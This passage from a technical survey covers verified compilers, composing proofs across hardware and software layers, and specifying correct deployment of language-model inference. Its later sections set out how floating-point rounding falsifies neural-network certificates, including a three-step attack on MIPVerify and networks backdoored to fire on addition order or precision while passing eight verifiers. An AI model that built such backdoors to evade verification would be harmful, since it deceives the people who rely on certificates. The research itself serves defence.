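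seL4's developers had a related worry. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser's explanation that CompCert would not complete seL4's chain of proofs, because it uses a different logic and may make different assumptions about C. This is why seL4's developers preferred to check GCC's output.

The theorem also depends on a model of the processor, which defines what each assembly instruction does. The KVX processor, for example, has a speculative load that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. The model in CompCert-KVX therefore returned 0 for any address outside the program's own blocks of memory. But the processor checks addresses a whole page at a time, so an address just past the end of a block can be on a valid page, in which case the load returns whatever is stored there. The proofs succeeded despite this error in the model, so an optimization that relied on the 0 could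 have been proved correct and still produced wrong code. The developers fixed the model by making the result undefined.

Several instruction models also omitted registers that the instruction overwrites. These errors seem to have been harmless only because CompCert happened not to keep data it needed later in those registers. Many compilers save time by not storing the return address in functions that call no others. If CompCert had added this optimization for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, it would have produced wrong code even though every proof still passed.

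Timing can be part of the model too. CompCert-KVX's processors wait if an instruction reads a register before its new value is ready, so wrong timing data in the compiler only slows the code. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that on a processor that doesn't wait, the instruction reads the old value, so the code's meaning depends on the timings. NVIDIA's machine code, whose instructions include waiting times, raises the same problem.

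**Writing the assembly code.** Most of the errors were in this last step. The verified passes produce a data structure, and unverified OCaml code turns it into text. This code also expands some "pseudo-instructions", such as copying a block of memory, into several real instructions. It has no proof partly because CompCert models memory as separate blocks, whereas a processor has a single range of addresses.

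In one error, CompCert wrote the operands of some fused multiply-add instructions in the wrong order. These instructions multiply two numbers and add a third, so the order affects the result. Another error was in the memory copy, where the code incorrectly tested whether two operands used the same register. On four types of processor, CompCert therefore compiled, assembled and linked programs with the wrong instructions and reported no error. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute the errors in this step to repetitive work and many special cases, and recommend ordinary, systematic testing.

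**Assembling, linking and calling other code.** An external assembler turns CompCert's assembly output into machine code, and an external linker joins the files into one program. Monniaux and Boulmé give no example of either tool corrupting a program. AbsInt sells a checker, Valex, that compares the final program with CompCert's output. Calls between CompCert's code and code from another compiler can also go wrong, for example if CompCert's code relies on the upper half of a 64-bit register being zero when the register holds a 32-bit value, but the other compiler leaves arbitrary bits there. CompCert also assumes that `malloc`, which allocates memory, never fails. In theory, a verified optimization could remove a program's check for that failure, though Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did.

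A tool called the extractor translates CompCert's verified functions from Rocq into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns them into an executable. An extractor error could make CompCert behave differently from the functions in the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no such error that had led to wrong code.

The extracted code also calls hand-written OCaml, such as parts of the register allocator. In Rocq, a function always returns the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return a new number each time. Monniaux and Boulmé show that two calls can be proved equal in Rocq yet return different results when the program runs. This could cause CompCert to produce wrong code only if it called such a function twice with the same input and depended on the results being equal. They consider that unlikely and found no such bug. Rocq itself is also in the trusted base,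 but they think a developer is unlikely to prove a false theorem by accident.

Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that researchers have given much attention to extraction and the assumptions about external code, where no errors have turned up. They would prioritize testing the models of assembly language and calling conventions against real machines.

### Floating-point arithmetic

*Verified Compilation of Floating-Point Computations* (Boldo, Jourdan and colleagues, 2015) describes CompCert as the first verified compiler that provably preserves the meaning of floating-point programs. CompCert uses the 32-bit and 64-bit formats of the IEEE 754 standard, and AbsInt's *CompCert changelog* lists basic support for a 16-bit type in release 25.04. Each operation rounds its result to the nearest representable number or, if two are equally near, to the one whose last binary digit is 0. CompCert keeps no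 extra precision between operations.

The compiled program therefore has to round at the same points as the source, which rules out many optimizations that would be valid for real numbers. This loop, for example, multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products, as a matrix product does for each of its entries:

```
float sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    sum += a[i] * b[i];
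```

A compiler could make it run faster by keeping four running totals in parallel and adding them at the end. But this groups the additions differently, which can change the result because of rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216 because each addition of 1 is rounded away, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218.

A compiler could also combine the multiplication and addition into one fused multiply-add instruction. This is faster, and usually more accurate because it rounds once instead of twice, but it can change the result. If a[i] and b[i] are both 1 + 2⁻¹² and the total so far is −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), separate operations give 0 and the fused instruction gives 2⁻²⁴. The compiler may not even replace x − x with 0, because the result is "not a number" if x is.

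*Icing*, by Becker, Darulova and colleagues, explains that programmers often turn on such optimizations, known as "fast-math", for programs that tolerate small errors, including neural networks. Verified compilers had to leave out these optimizations because they would make the correctness theorem false.

Optimizations that keep every operation and its rounding are still possible. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) adds one to a version of CompCert that moves a calculation out of a loop if the result is the same on every pass. This greatly speeds up some linear algebra code. CompCert is therefore slow on matrix code partly because nobody has yet proved some of the allowed optimizations correct, and partly because its theorem forbids others.

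Icing, a small experimental language, changes the theorem to allow fast-math. Programmers mark the expressions that the compiler may rearrange, and a list of rules defines the permitted changes, such as regrouping additions or using fused multiply-add. A marked expression has several acceptable results, one for each way of applying the rules. Becker and colleagues proved that code from their optimizers always produces one of these results, and they linked Icing to CakeML, a verified compiler for a different language.

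Icing's guarantee is weaker than CompCert's. A bound on the source program's rounding error may not hold for the compiled program, because the compiler may have picked a different acceptable result. Icing lets programmers attach conditions to each rule, so they can use a separate error analysis to control where the compiler may apply it.

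## How would proofs about separate layers join into one argument?

CompCert's theorem ends at assembly code, and seL4's ends, at best, at machine code. A conclusion about a running machine needs further theorems, each proving what the one above it assumes. In outline, a layer's theorem has the form

if the layer below meets its specification, then this layer meets its own.

Two such theorems join only if the specification assumed for the upper layer is the same one proved for the lower layer. Research groups have built small systems this way since the 1980s, and several of their difficulties arose where the proofs had to join.

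### Systems with proofs at several layers

Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) built an early example of such an argument, which Bevier, Hunt and colleagues (1989) described in *Special Issue on System Verification*. A compiler translated a small language related to Pascal into an assembly language called Piton. An assembler, linker and loader turned Piton into machine code for a 32-bit processor, the FM8502, and Hunt proved that the processor's gate-level design implements its instructions. All the proofs used one theorem prover, Nqthm. Together they showed that a program compiled and loaded in this way behaves on the gate-level design as its language definition requires. CLI also verified a simple operating-system kernel.

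Nobody could manufacture the FM8502, because its design ignored limits that chip-making tools impose, such as how many gates one output can drive. In 1991 Hunt and a colleague designed and verified a replacement, the FM9001, which was made into a chip. Moore changed the part of his assembler that generates machine code and proved that part again, so the rest of the stack could move to the new processor. Another researcher, Wilding, then ran a program that plays Nim on the FM9001. Nobody had tested the processor, the Piton tools or the program in the usual way, and Wilding reported that each worked the first time.

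Nim is a very small program, though. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Moore considered CLI's programming languages too simple for practical use. The languages had no input or output, and CLI's compilers could not run on CLI's own stack.

The Verisoft project of the 2000s used a more realistic processor, VAMP, which overlaps instructions and can execute them out of order. Programmers wrote in C0, a language similar to a subset of C, and a verified compilation algorithm translated C0 into VAMP's machine code. The proofs ran from C0 source to a hardware description written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. An unproved tool then translated that description into Verilog, a standard language for circuits. Lööw and colleagues also note that Verisoft verified only the code generator in the compiler's implementation, about 1,500 lines,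 and not its parsing or its input and output.

Lööw and colleagues wanted a single theorem that reached the Verilog. They started from CakeML, a functional programming language with a verified compiler, and designed a simple processor for it called Silver. One of their examples is a program that counts the words in its input. Its correctness rests on four theorems:

1. The CakeML program ends successfully, and its output is the number of words in the input.
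2. The compiled machine code does only what the CakeML program could do, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.
3. The machine code for system calls, which the team wrote by hand, reads and writes data as CakeML's library expects.
4. For any number of instructions k, there is a number of clock cycles m such that the circuit after m cycles is in the state that the instruction set requires after k instructions.

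The combined theorem applies if the input is no larger than about 5 MB and the memory holds the right program and data at the start. Under these conditions, the Verilog circuit reaches a halted state and stays there. If the exit code indicates success, the output is the correct word count. Otherwise, the output may be cut short.

The definitions of CakeML and of Silver's instruction set do not appear in the final theorem, so a mistake in either could have made the proof fail but cannot make the theorem false. Lööw and colleagues therefore count only the top layer, the bottom layer and the proof checker in the trusted base. Their bottom layer includes the formal model of Verilog, the commercial tool that turned the Verilog into a configuration for a programmable chip, and the chip and its memory. It also includes a Python script, running under Linux on a neighbouring Arm core, that loaded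 the memory and handled output.

The same method produced a theorem about the CakeML compiler running on Silver. Silver is slow, partly because it does not overlap instructions. It needed around four hours to compile a one-line program that an Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds.

Unlike a word-counting program, a controller or server should run indefinitely. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) verifies a device that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network messages. The code repository, mit-plv's *bedrock2*, contains a C-like language, a compiler with a handful of phases, and a RISC-V processor called Kami with a four-stage pipeline. The final theorem concerns the device's inputs and outputs, and depends on an invariant that is true at the start, remains true after every machine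 step, and implies that all input and output so far has been acceptable. The language has no recursion or function pointers, which keeps the proofs manageable, and the network card is unverified.

The largest and newest of these systems is the version of xv6 that Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. xv6 is a teaching version of Unix, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. AI agents helped write the proof, which took 102 days and has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. One theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers eight processor cores, interrupts and power failures.

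Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorems directly about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so they did not need a theorem about a compiler to connect C to machine code, and they did not have to trust GCC. Their proofs rely on a published model of RISC-V. They added memory and devices to the model and fixed a bug in it. Unlike the proofs for Silver and Kami, theirs stop at this model and do not continue down to a circuit.

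### Why neighbouring proofs must share a model

Erbsen and colleagues explain that bugs tend to appear between layers when their developers make subtly different assumptions. If each team proves its layer correct against its own model of the interface, both proofs can succeed and the combined system can still fail. If both teams use the same model, the mismatch prevents a proof from going through.

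Sharing a model is hard because people write models for different purposes. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a central challenge for instruction sets, since verifiers, debuggers and other tools use their definitions in different ways. The light-bulb project had two definitions of RISC-V, one suited to hardware and one to software, and had to prove that they match.

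Lööw and colleagues found several problems when they joined CakeML to Silver:

- The compiler's theorem had a long premise about the state of the machine, and parts of it, about the alignment of pointers, were inconsistent. If a premise can never be true, the theorem holds trivially and guarantees nothing. Nobody had noticed until the team tried to prove the premise for a particular machine.
- Programs stopped unexpectedly when the team first ran them, because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. The compiler's theorem had not ruled this out. It allowed programs to run out of memory, and the failed start-up checks counted as that.
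- The processor theorem matched the circuit to the instruction set at certain clock cycles, but one instruction takes several cycles. The team needed another proof that nothing visible changes between those moments once a program has halted.

The first two were faults in a theorem that a proof assistant had already checked. All three were easy enough to repair, but the team reports that connecting the layers took much more work than expected. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) mentions a similar case, CertiCoq, which compiles Rocq programs to C that CompCert can then compile. CertiCoq's components have proofs, but the theorem that combines them is still unfinished.

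seL4 and CompCert are the best-known pair of proofs that don't join. seL4's developers tried compiling the kernel with CompCert around 2012, and the compiled kernel was slower. The difference in logic was a further obstacle. Neither Rocq nor Isabelle/HOL can check the other's proofs, so someone would have to restate one theorem in the other system and trust the restatement. Translation is awkward because even Rocq's standard library uses a kind of type that Isabelle doesn't support.

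CompCert and seL4 also define C differently, which is a deeper obstacle. CompCert has to compile other people's programs, so its definition stays close to the C standard. seL4's proofs concern one program and one compiler, so its model of C adopts GCC's choice where the standard leaves a choice to the compiler. The model also permits some operations that the standard leaves undefined, particularly in memory allocation, because a kernel has to create and divide up memory itself instead of calling `malloc` as an ordinary C program does.

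CompCert's theorem covers only programs that never go wrong by CompCert's definition. One seL4 developer expected CompCert to translate the kernel correctly, but doubted that the team could prove the kernel meets this condition, which they would need to do to apply the theorem.

The attempt still exposed a hidden assumption in unverified code, which relied on a 4,096-byte structure fitting on a single page of memory. Nothing in the source code ensured this, but GCC happened to place the structure correctly.

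Checking GCC's output avoids the disagreement about C. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that seL4's model of C doesn't have to agree with the standard, as long as the machine code agrees with the model. If GCC had a defect and the model of C had the same one, the check would still succeed, and the rest of the proof would account for the odd behaviour.

Proofs about separate layers can combine into one theorem even when the layers use different languages and proof methods. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues verified a small server that flips one bit of stored state when it receives an authenticated message. They wrote some of its libraries as functional programs, others in a C-like language and others in machine code, and used a different style of proof for each. But all the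 proofs were in Rocq, and combined into one theorem that mentions no programming language except machine code. In *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* (2023), Erbsen recommends that developers do this generally, by proving both sides of every interface and then stating the final theorem without mentioning the interfaces.

AI verification could easily repeat the mismatch between seL4 and CompCert. TorchLean's networks and the PTX model by Koska, Koska and Koska are both written in Lean, so they at least share a logic. But TorchLean's networks deal with arrays of numbers, while the PTX model deals with bytes at addresses in GPU memory. Someone would still have to prove which bytes represent which array, and that both models round numbers the same way.

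### The statement an AI system would need

The final theorem for the word counter compared the output with the correct count, and the natural standard for a language model is the ideal network. Let c be a context, which consists of the user's input and the answer written so far. The ideal network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ(c), called a logit. Let ẑᵢ(c, e) be the score the machine computes in environment e, which specifies the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch.

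The numerical part of the statement would be that, for every permitted context c, environment e and token i,

|ẑᵢ(c, e) − zᵢ(c)| ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerance. Users see tokens rather than scores, so the statement must also cover how the engine picks one. With greedy choice, the engine always takes the token with the highest score. If the ideal network's top token leads every other by more than 2τ, the machine picks the same token, because the leader can lose at most τ and a rival can gain at most τ. A robustness theorem therefore needs a margin to survive deployment. It must show that the winning label leads by more than 2τ throughout the neighbourhood.

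If the engine samples at random, the requirement concerns probabilities:

D(P_machine(· | c, e), P_ideal(· | c)) ≤ δ,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of tokens. For plain sampling at temperature 1, where probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a tolerance of τ on the scores guarantees that D is at most tanh(τ/2), or roughly τ/2.

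Cut-offs break this relationship. Many engines keep only the k highest-scoring tokens and sample from those. If a tiny error swaps the tokens ranked k and k + 1, the machine can produce a token that the ideal sampler excludes and can no longer produce one that it allows. A theorem about such an engine would have to require a gap between the two scores at the cut-off, or permit either token.

The statement has to hold for every permitted prefix, including prefixes that the ideal network would not have written. "Permitted" would cover limits such as the maximum context length. With greedy choice, if the machine and the ideal network choose the same first token, they have the same context for the second, so the statement applies again, and by induction they produce the same answer. With sampling, the machine can produce many different sequences, and the statement must hold at every step of each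 one.

The statement should also specify when the system may return an error instead of a token. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. Similarly, a server that never answered would satisfy a theorem of this kind about a language model. CakeML's start-up failures show the danger of allowing errors too broadly.

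### What each layer owes

To prove this statement, a team would have to divide it among the layers of the stack. A possible division is:

| Layer | What its proof must establish |
|---|---|
| Weight file | GPU memory holds the weights of the intended model, with every array in its proper place and format |
| Numerical format | Rounding moves the scores by no more than a stated amount, and no calculation overflows or produces "not a number" |
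| Model graph | The operations, padding and masks are those of the network in the theorem |
| Serving engine | Text becomes the right token numbers, each request uses only its own stored results, sampling follows the settings, and the answer goes to the right user |
| Graph compiler | The rearranged graph computes the same function, or one within a stated tolerance |
| Inference kernels | For every array size the engine may pass, the kernel computes its operation within tolerance and writes nothing outside its output |
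| PTX and machine code | Each translation preserves the kernel's behaviour, including the order of memory accesses and the waiting times |
| Driver and firmware | The right kernels run on the right data, and no kernel reads an array before it is complete |
| Operating system | No other program or device can change the engine's code or data |
| Chip | Every instruction does what its formal model predicts, including how it rounds |

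Much of what must be proved is unrelated to rounding, such as that the engine loads the right weights. If it loads last month's weights, every matrix product can be accurate and every answer can still come from the wrong model. No numerical tolerance covers that error, so the weights must match exactly. A proof might show that the engine computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, compares it with the fingerprint of the intended model, and copies exactly those bytes to the GPU. The operating system and driver would then have to guarantee that the bytes stay unchanged.

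Isolation between users is a similar obligation. Suppose the engine reuses a block of GPU memory that still holds results from one person's conversation, and a wrong index lets another person's request read them. The second person gets a fluent answer computed partly from the first person's conversation. The proof has to rule this out for every order in which requests can start, pause and finish.

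seL4's integrity and confidentiality theorems have the right form for this purpose, but they don't cover a GPU that writes directly to memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich show that a proof can include such a device, since their model has a disk controller that writes to memory while the processor cores run. A GPU would need a model too, and it is a far more complicated device than a disk controller.

Sampling can go wrong even when the scores are right. The engine might apply the temperature twice, or use the settings of another request in the same batch. A specification could define the chosen token as a function of the scores, the settings and a random number. The proof would show that the engine computes this function, and the correctness of the random number generator would remain a separate assumption.

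### An error budget for one token

The numerical obligations allow some error, but the errors of different layers add up. In an invented example, the ideal network's two highest logits at some point in an answer are 12.40 and 12.31. The gap is 0.09, so greedy choice is guaranteed to pick the same token only if each logit moves by less than 0.045.

To keep track of the errors, the team describes a series of versions of the network, each closer to the deployed one, and bounds how far each change can move any logit:

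| Change from the previous version | Largest movement of any logit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical format: round weights and intermediate results | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Inference kernels: add numbers in a different order | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Graph compiler: use a cheaper formula for exponentials | 0.002 | 0.042 |

In the worst case, the leading logit falls to 12.358 and the competing logit rises to 12.352. Their order stays the same, with 0.003 of the budget left.

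The operator then saves memory by storing the results from earlier tokens in a smaller format, which can move each logit by up to another 0.010 and brings the total to 0.052. The leader could now fall to 12.348 while its rival rises to 12.362, so the proof no longer guarantees that the machine will pick the same token. It may well still do so, since the errors could be smaller than their bounds or could push both logits the same way.

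The bounds can be added only if each one starts from exactly the version where the previous one ended. If the kernel team assumed 32-bit weights but the format team had already rounded them to bfloat16, nobody has bounded the difference between those two versions, so the total of 0.042 is not proven.

Each bound also has to cover the error's effect on the final logits. A kernel near the start of the network might be accurate to within 0.0005, but later operations could enlarge that error sixty-fold, to 0.030. A proof about the kernel alone would not cover that growth.

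The budget in the example is tight for real formats. Near 12, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding just the final logits to bfloat16 can move each of them by up to 0.03125, which is slightly more than the example allows for the whole numerical format.

Other contexts will have smaller gaps, and in some the top two logits may be practically equal. No fixed tolerance above zero can then guarantee the same greedy choice everywhere. A weaker specification avoids the problem by permitting any token whose ideal logit is within 2τ of the highest. If every logit is accurate to within τ, the machine always meets this specification. With τ = 0.052, both tokens in the example are acceptable, just as seL4's abstract scheduler allows any thread that is ready to run. A proof about the answer must then cover every permitted choice.

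### How one token changes the rest of an answer

Suppose the prompt asks for a weekend trip in Italy, and the two leading tokens, "Rome" and "Florence", have nearly equal scores. A tiny numerical error can then swap them, and the chosen token becomes part of the next context. After "Florence", the network gives high scores to the Uffizi and low ones to the Colosseum. It may compute these scores very accurately, but for a context that the ideal network would never have produced. The hotels, train times and prices that follow can all be different.

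The tolerance limits how much the two networks' scores can differ for the same context, but not how much the scores can change when the context changes. A wrong token alters the text, and if the model is operating other software, the token may also be part of a command whose result becomes part of the next context.

Sampling raises the same problem in terms of probability, because a tolerance that looks strict for one token can guarantee very little about a long answer. With τ = 0.042, the bound on D for a single token is about 0.021. The ideal and deployed samplers can then be paired so that, if they have agreed so far, they choose different tokens at the next step with a probability of at most 2.1%. Over 100 tokens, this guarantees only that the two answers are identical with a probability of at least 12%. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 tokens would require a τ of about 0.00002. Actual agreement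 may be much better than these worst-case figures, but the argument can rely only on bounds that have been proved.

### When exact agreement is easier

A team could write a reference program that fixes the numerical format, the order of every addition and the rounding after every step, then compare the layers below with that program instead of with the ideal network. Those layers would have to agree with it bitwise, meaning that the deployed system produces exactly the same bits as the reference program for every permitted context. Only the theorem comparing the reference program with the ideal network would involve a tolerance.

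Proofs of exact agreement are simpler to combine, because nobody has to add up errors or work out how later operations enlarge them. If the graph compiler, the kernels and the machine code each preserve every bit, then the whole chain does too. With the same random numbers, cut-offs in sampling also stop being a problem, because identical scores always fall on the same side of a cut-off.

Bit-for-bit equality is the natural specification for layers that have no reason to change any numbers. Loading weights, copying arrays between GPUs and storing results for later tokens should all preserve every bit. A tolerance would make the proof harder and the result weaker, and it could hide mistakes. If a faulty copy moves a logit by 0.001, a test that allows 0.045 will miss the error that an exact comparison would detect.

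Exact agreement also helps when the evidence about a model comes from testing. Developers evaluate a deployed network, which has its own rounding. If a later version matches that network bit for bit and uses the same random numbers, it gives the same answers to the same test questions. Showing this requires no error analysis and no reference to the ideal network.

Requiring exact agreement with the reference program limits speed and flexibility. As with CompCert's treatment of floating-point arithmetic, the implementation may not regroup additions or merge a multiplication with an addition unless the reference program does the same. On a GPU, the fastest order of additions can depend on the size of the batch, so the reference would have to fix an order that doesn't vary with the other requests. Switching to a smaller numerical format will always break exact agreement with the old version.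 The operator then needs either a new reference program, with a new comparison to the ideal network, or an error tolerance for that one step.

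## Does a proof about a neural network hold for the program that runs it?

Most published certificates for neural networks do not allow for rounding error. The verifier proves a property of the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but the program runs in floating point. For ordinary networks the outputs usually differ only slightly, but the difference has been enough to make certificates false, and someone who controls the weights can make it as large as they like.

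### Why the order of additions matters

CompCert must not regroup floating-point additions, because rounding makes the result depend on their order. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the 32-bit format can represent only even whole numbers. As a result, (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218.

Each neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the weight file does not specify the order. The order depends on the library, the hardware and the number of inputs processed together. In exact arithmetic every order gives the same sum, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic does not account for the order.

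Many verifiers guard against rounding in their own calculations by using interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. But for (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ every step is exact, so the interval contains only 16,777,218. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 in turn gets 16,777,216, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues use this example to prove that interval methods can miss outputs of the deployed network, and they show that the more elaborate methods in leading verifiers have the same weakness.

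Intervals are safe if the verifier adds in the same order as the machine, with the same precision. If the machine's order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can.

### False certificates for ordinary networks

Researchers had already noticed that verifiers occasionally gave wrong answers, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to produce such errors systematically. They trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and attacked certificates from MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, which is meant either to prove robustness or to find a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a set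 of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables indicate which neurons are active.

The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Find the permitted change to that image that brings the classifier closest to a different label. In exact arithmetic, the correct label is now barely ahead.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors put another label in front.

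Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset against five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. Because they had adjusted each image so that MIPVerify would only just certify it, the success rate does not indicate how often certificates fail in normal use.

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger neighbourhood than the one claimed, for example 0.1 instead of 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the extra margin exceeds the rounding error. Murray later tested how far natural slack protects the certificates issued by Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which computes in exact fractions and has its own machine-checked proof. The certifier overestimates the network's sensitivity, which leaves some room for rounding.

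For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none at the usual radii. He then added one million to the output of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network labelled differently. Using the same method on CIFAR-10, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them.

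### Backdoors that exist only in the deployed network

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour when deployed is almost unrelated to what their certificates guarantee. They added a "detector" neuron to an MNIST classifier, with weights that make its output depend on the machine running it. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. One of these values leaves the classifier's scores unchanged, and the other moves every score to the neighbouring label. With one such detector, the same weights were 98.11% accurate in 64-bit and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

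Three more networks detect the order of additions. The hardest to catch, Order3, adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. From left to right this gives 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, each 1 disappears in rounding and the total is 0, which triggers the backdoor. The researchers ran all three networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images:

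| Network | Images per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order1 | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Order2 | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order2 | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Order3 | 1 or 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the networks. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would have certified none of the 100 test images. All eight caught Order1. Four of them (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN) missed Order2 and certified 97% of the images as robust. All eight missed Order3 and the network that detects precision, certifying between 94% and 97% of the images, about the same as for the original classifier. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, since none of the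 methods guarantees them.

Order3's backdoor did not fire in any of the eight environments, so the verifiers' failure there concerns only a possible deployment. The enormous weights are easy to spot, although the researchers suggest ways to spread them over several layers. The attack matters most to someone who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

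Murray's own certifier includes rounding in the proof. The usual Lipschitz method limits how fast the winning label's lead can shrink as the input moves. Floating-point networks have no such limit, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. So Murray keeps the limit L for the ideal network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let m be the computed lead over another label at input x, E₁ a bound on the rounding error in that lead, and E₂ a bound on the same error at every input within distance ε. The certifier accepts x if, for every other label,

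m − E₁ − Lε − E₂ > 0.

Subtracting E₁ gives a lower bound on the exact lead at x. Subtracting Lε extends this bound to the exact lead at any nearby input, and subtracting E₂ extends it to the lead the machine would compute there.

To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier works through the network layer by layer. If each operation can change its result by at most a fraction u, then the error in a sum of n products is at most

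(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. This holds for every order of addition, so the certifier doesn't have to search for the worst one. It also has to prove that nothing overflows, because the bound fails if something does.

In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, so for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network the factor is about 0.0002. In the 16-bit format float16, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is about 3.5, so the possible error is larger than anything the sum could be. Murray's method certified nothing in float16. The results in 32-bit arithmetic, as percentages of test inputs certified, were:

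| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| HIGGS particle-physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The last column replaces part of the worst-case rounding error with a measured value, found by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 network's heavy losses come from its images, whose values are large compared with the small changes the certificate covers. Its size does not explain them, because it has the same hidden layers as the EMNIST network.

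The certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. But it handles only fully connected layers and activation functions that need no rounding, so it can't certify a language model's attention layers. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

### Verifying the code instead

Another approach is to treat the network as an ordinary C program and give it to a software verifier, which reasons about the exact effect of each floating-point operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example of what this can reveal. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), should never decrease as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at an input slightly above 15.

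The same paper tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters and 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a tool answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. The average rate of correct answers was 42% for single layers, but 3% and 0% for two sets of networks taken from the yearly verification competition.

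Progress has been uneven too. ESBMC, the most successful tool without wrong answers in the main test, solved 162 problems in its 2024 version, 231 in 2025 (with ten wrong answers) and 114 in 2026. Even if such tools could handle language models, which have billions of parameters, a proof about C code would not cover the GPU kernels that normally run them.

Rounding can remove a counterexample as well as create one. Verifiers had found two properties to be false, but the researchers could not reproduce any of the known counterexamples in the C version, so they left both properties out.

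### Exact and integer arithmetic

Jia and Rinard considered repairing mixed-integer verifiers directly. A solver could work in exact fractions, but its results would apply only to a network that also computes exactly, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic. A more practical solver would round every bound outwards and include the deployed network's rounding errors in its constraints. Its proofs would then depend on how that network computes, and might no longer apply if the operator switched to Winograd convolution or bfloat16.

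Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integer addition is exact in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard point out that floating-point hardware can also produce exact sums. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the total rounding error is at most E, and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact answer.

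Binarised networks are the most heavily quantised, since their weights and activations take only two values each. Verifiers for them can be both sound and complete, but developers have to train and deploy a much more restricted kind of network. In 2020 Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied the robustness of quantised networks far less than that of ordinary ones.

Many quantised language models would not qualify anyway, because they convert their weights, which are stored as small integers to save memory, back to floating point before multiplying.

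### Why quantisation invalidates a certificate

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value in a coarser set. The result is a new network, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose the lead of one label over another is

0.54x₁ − 0.36x₂,

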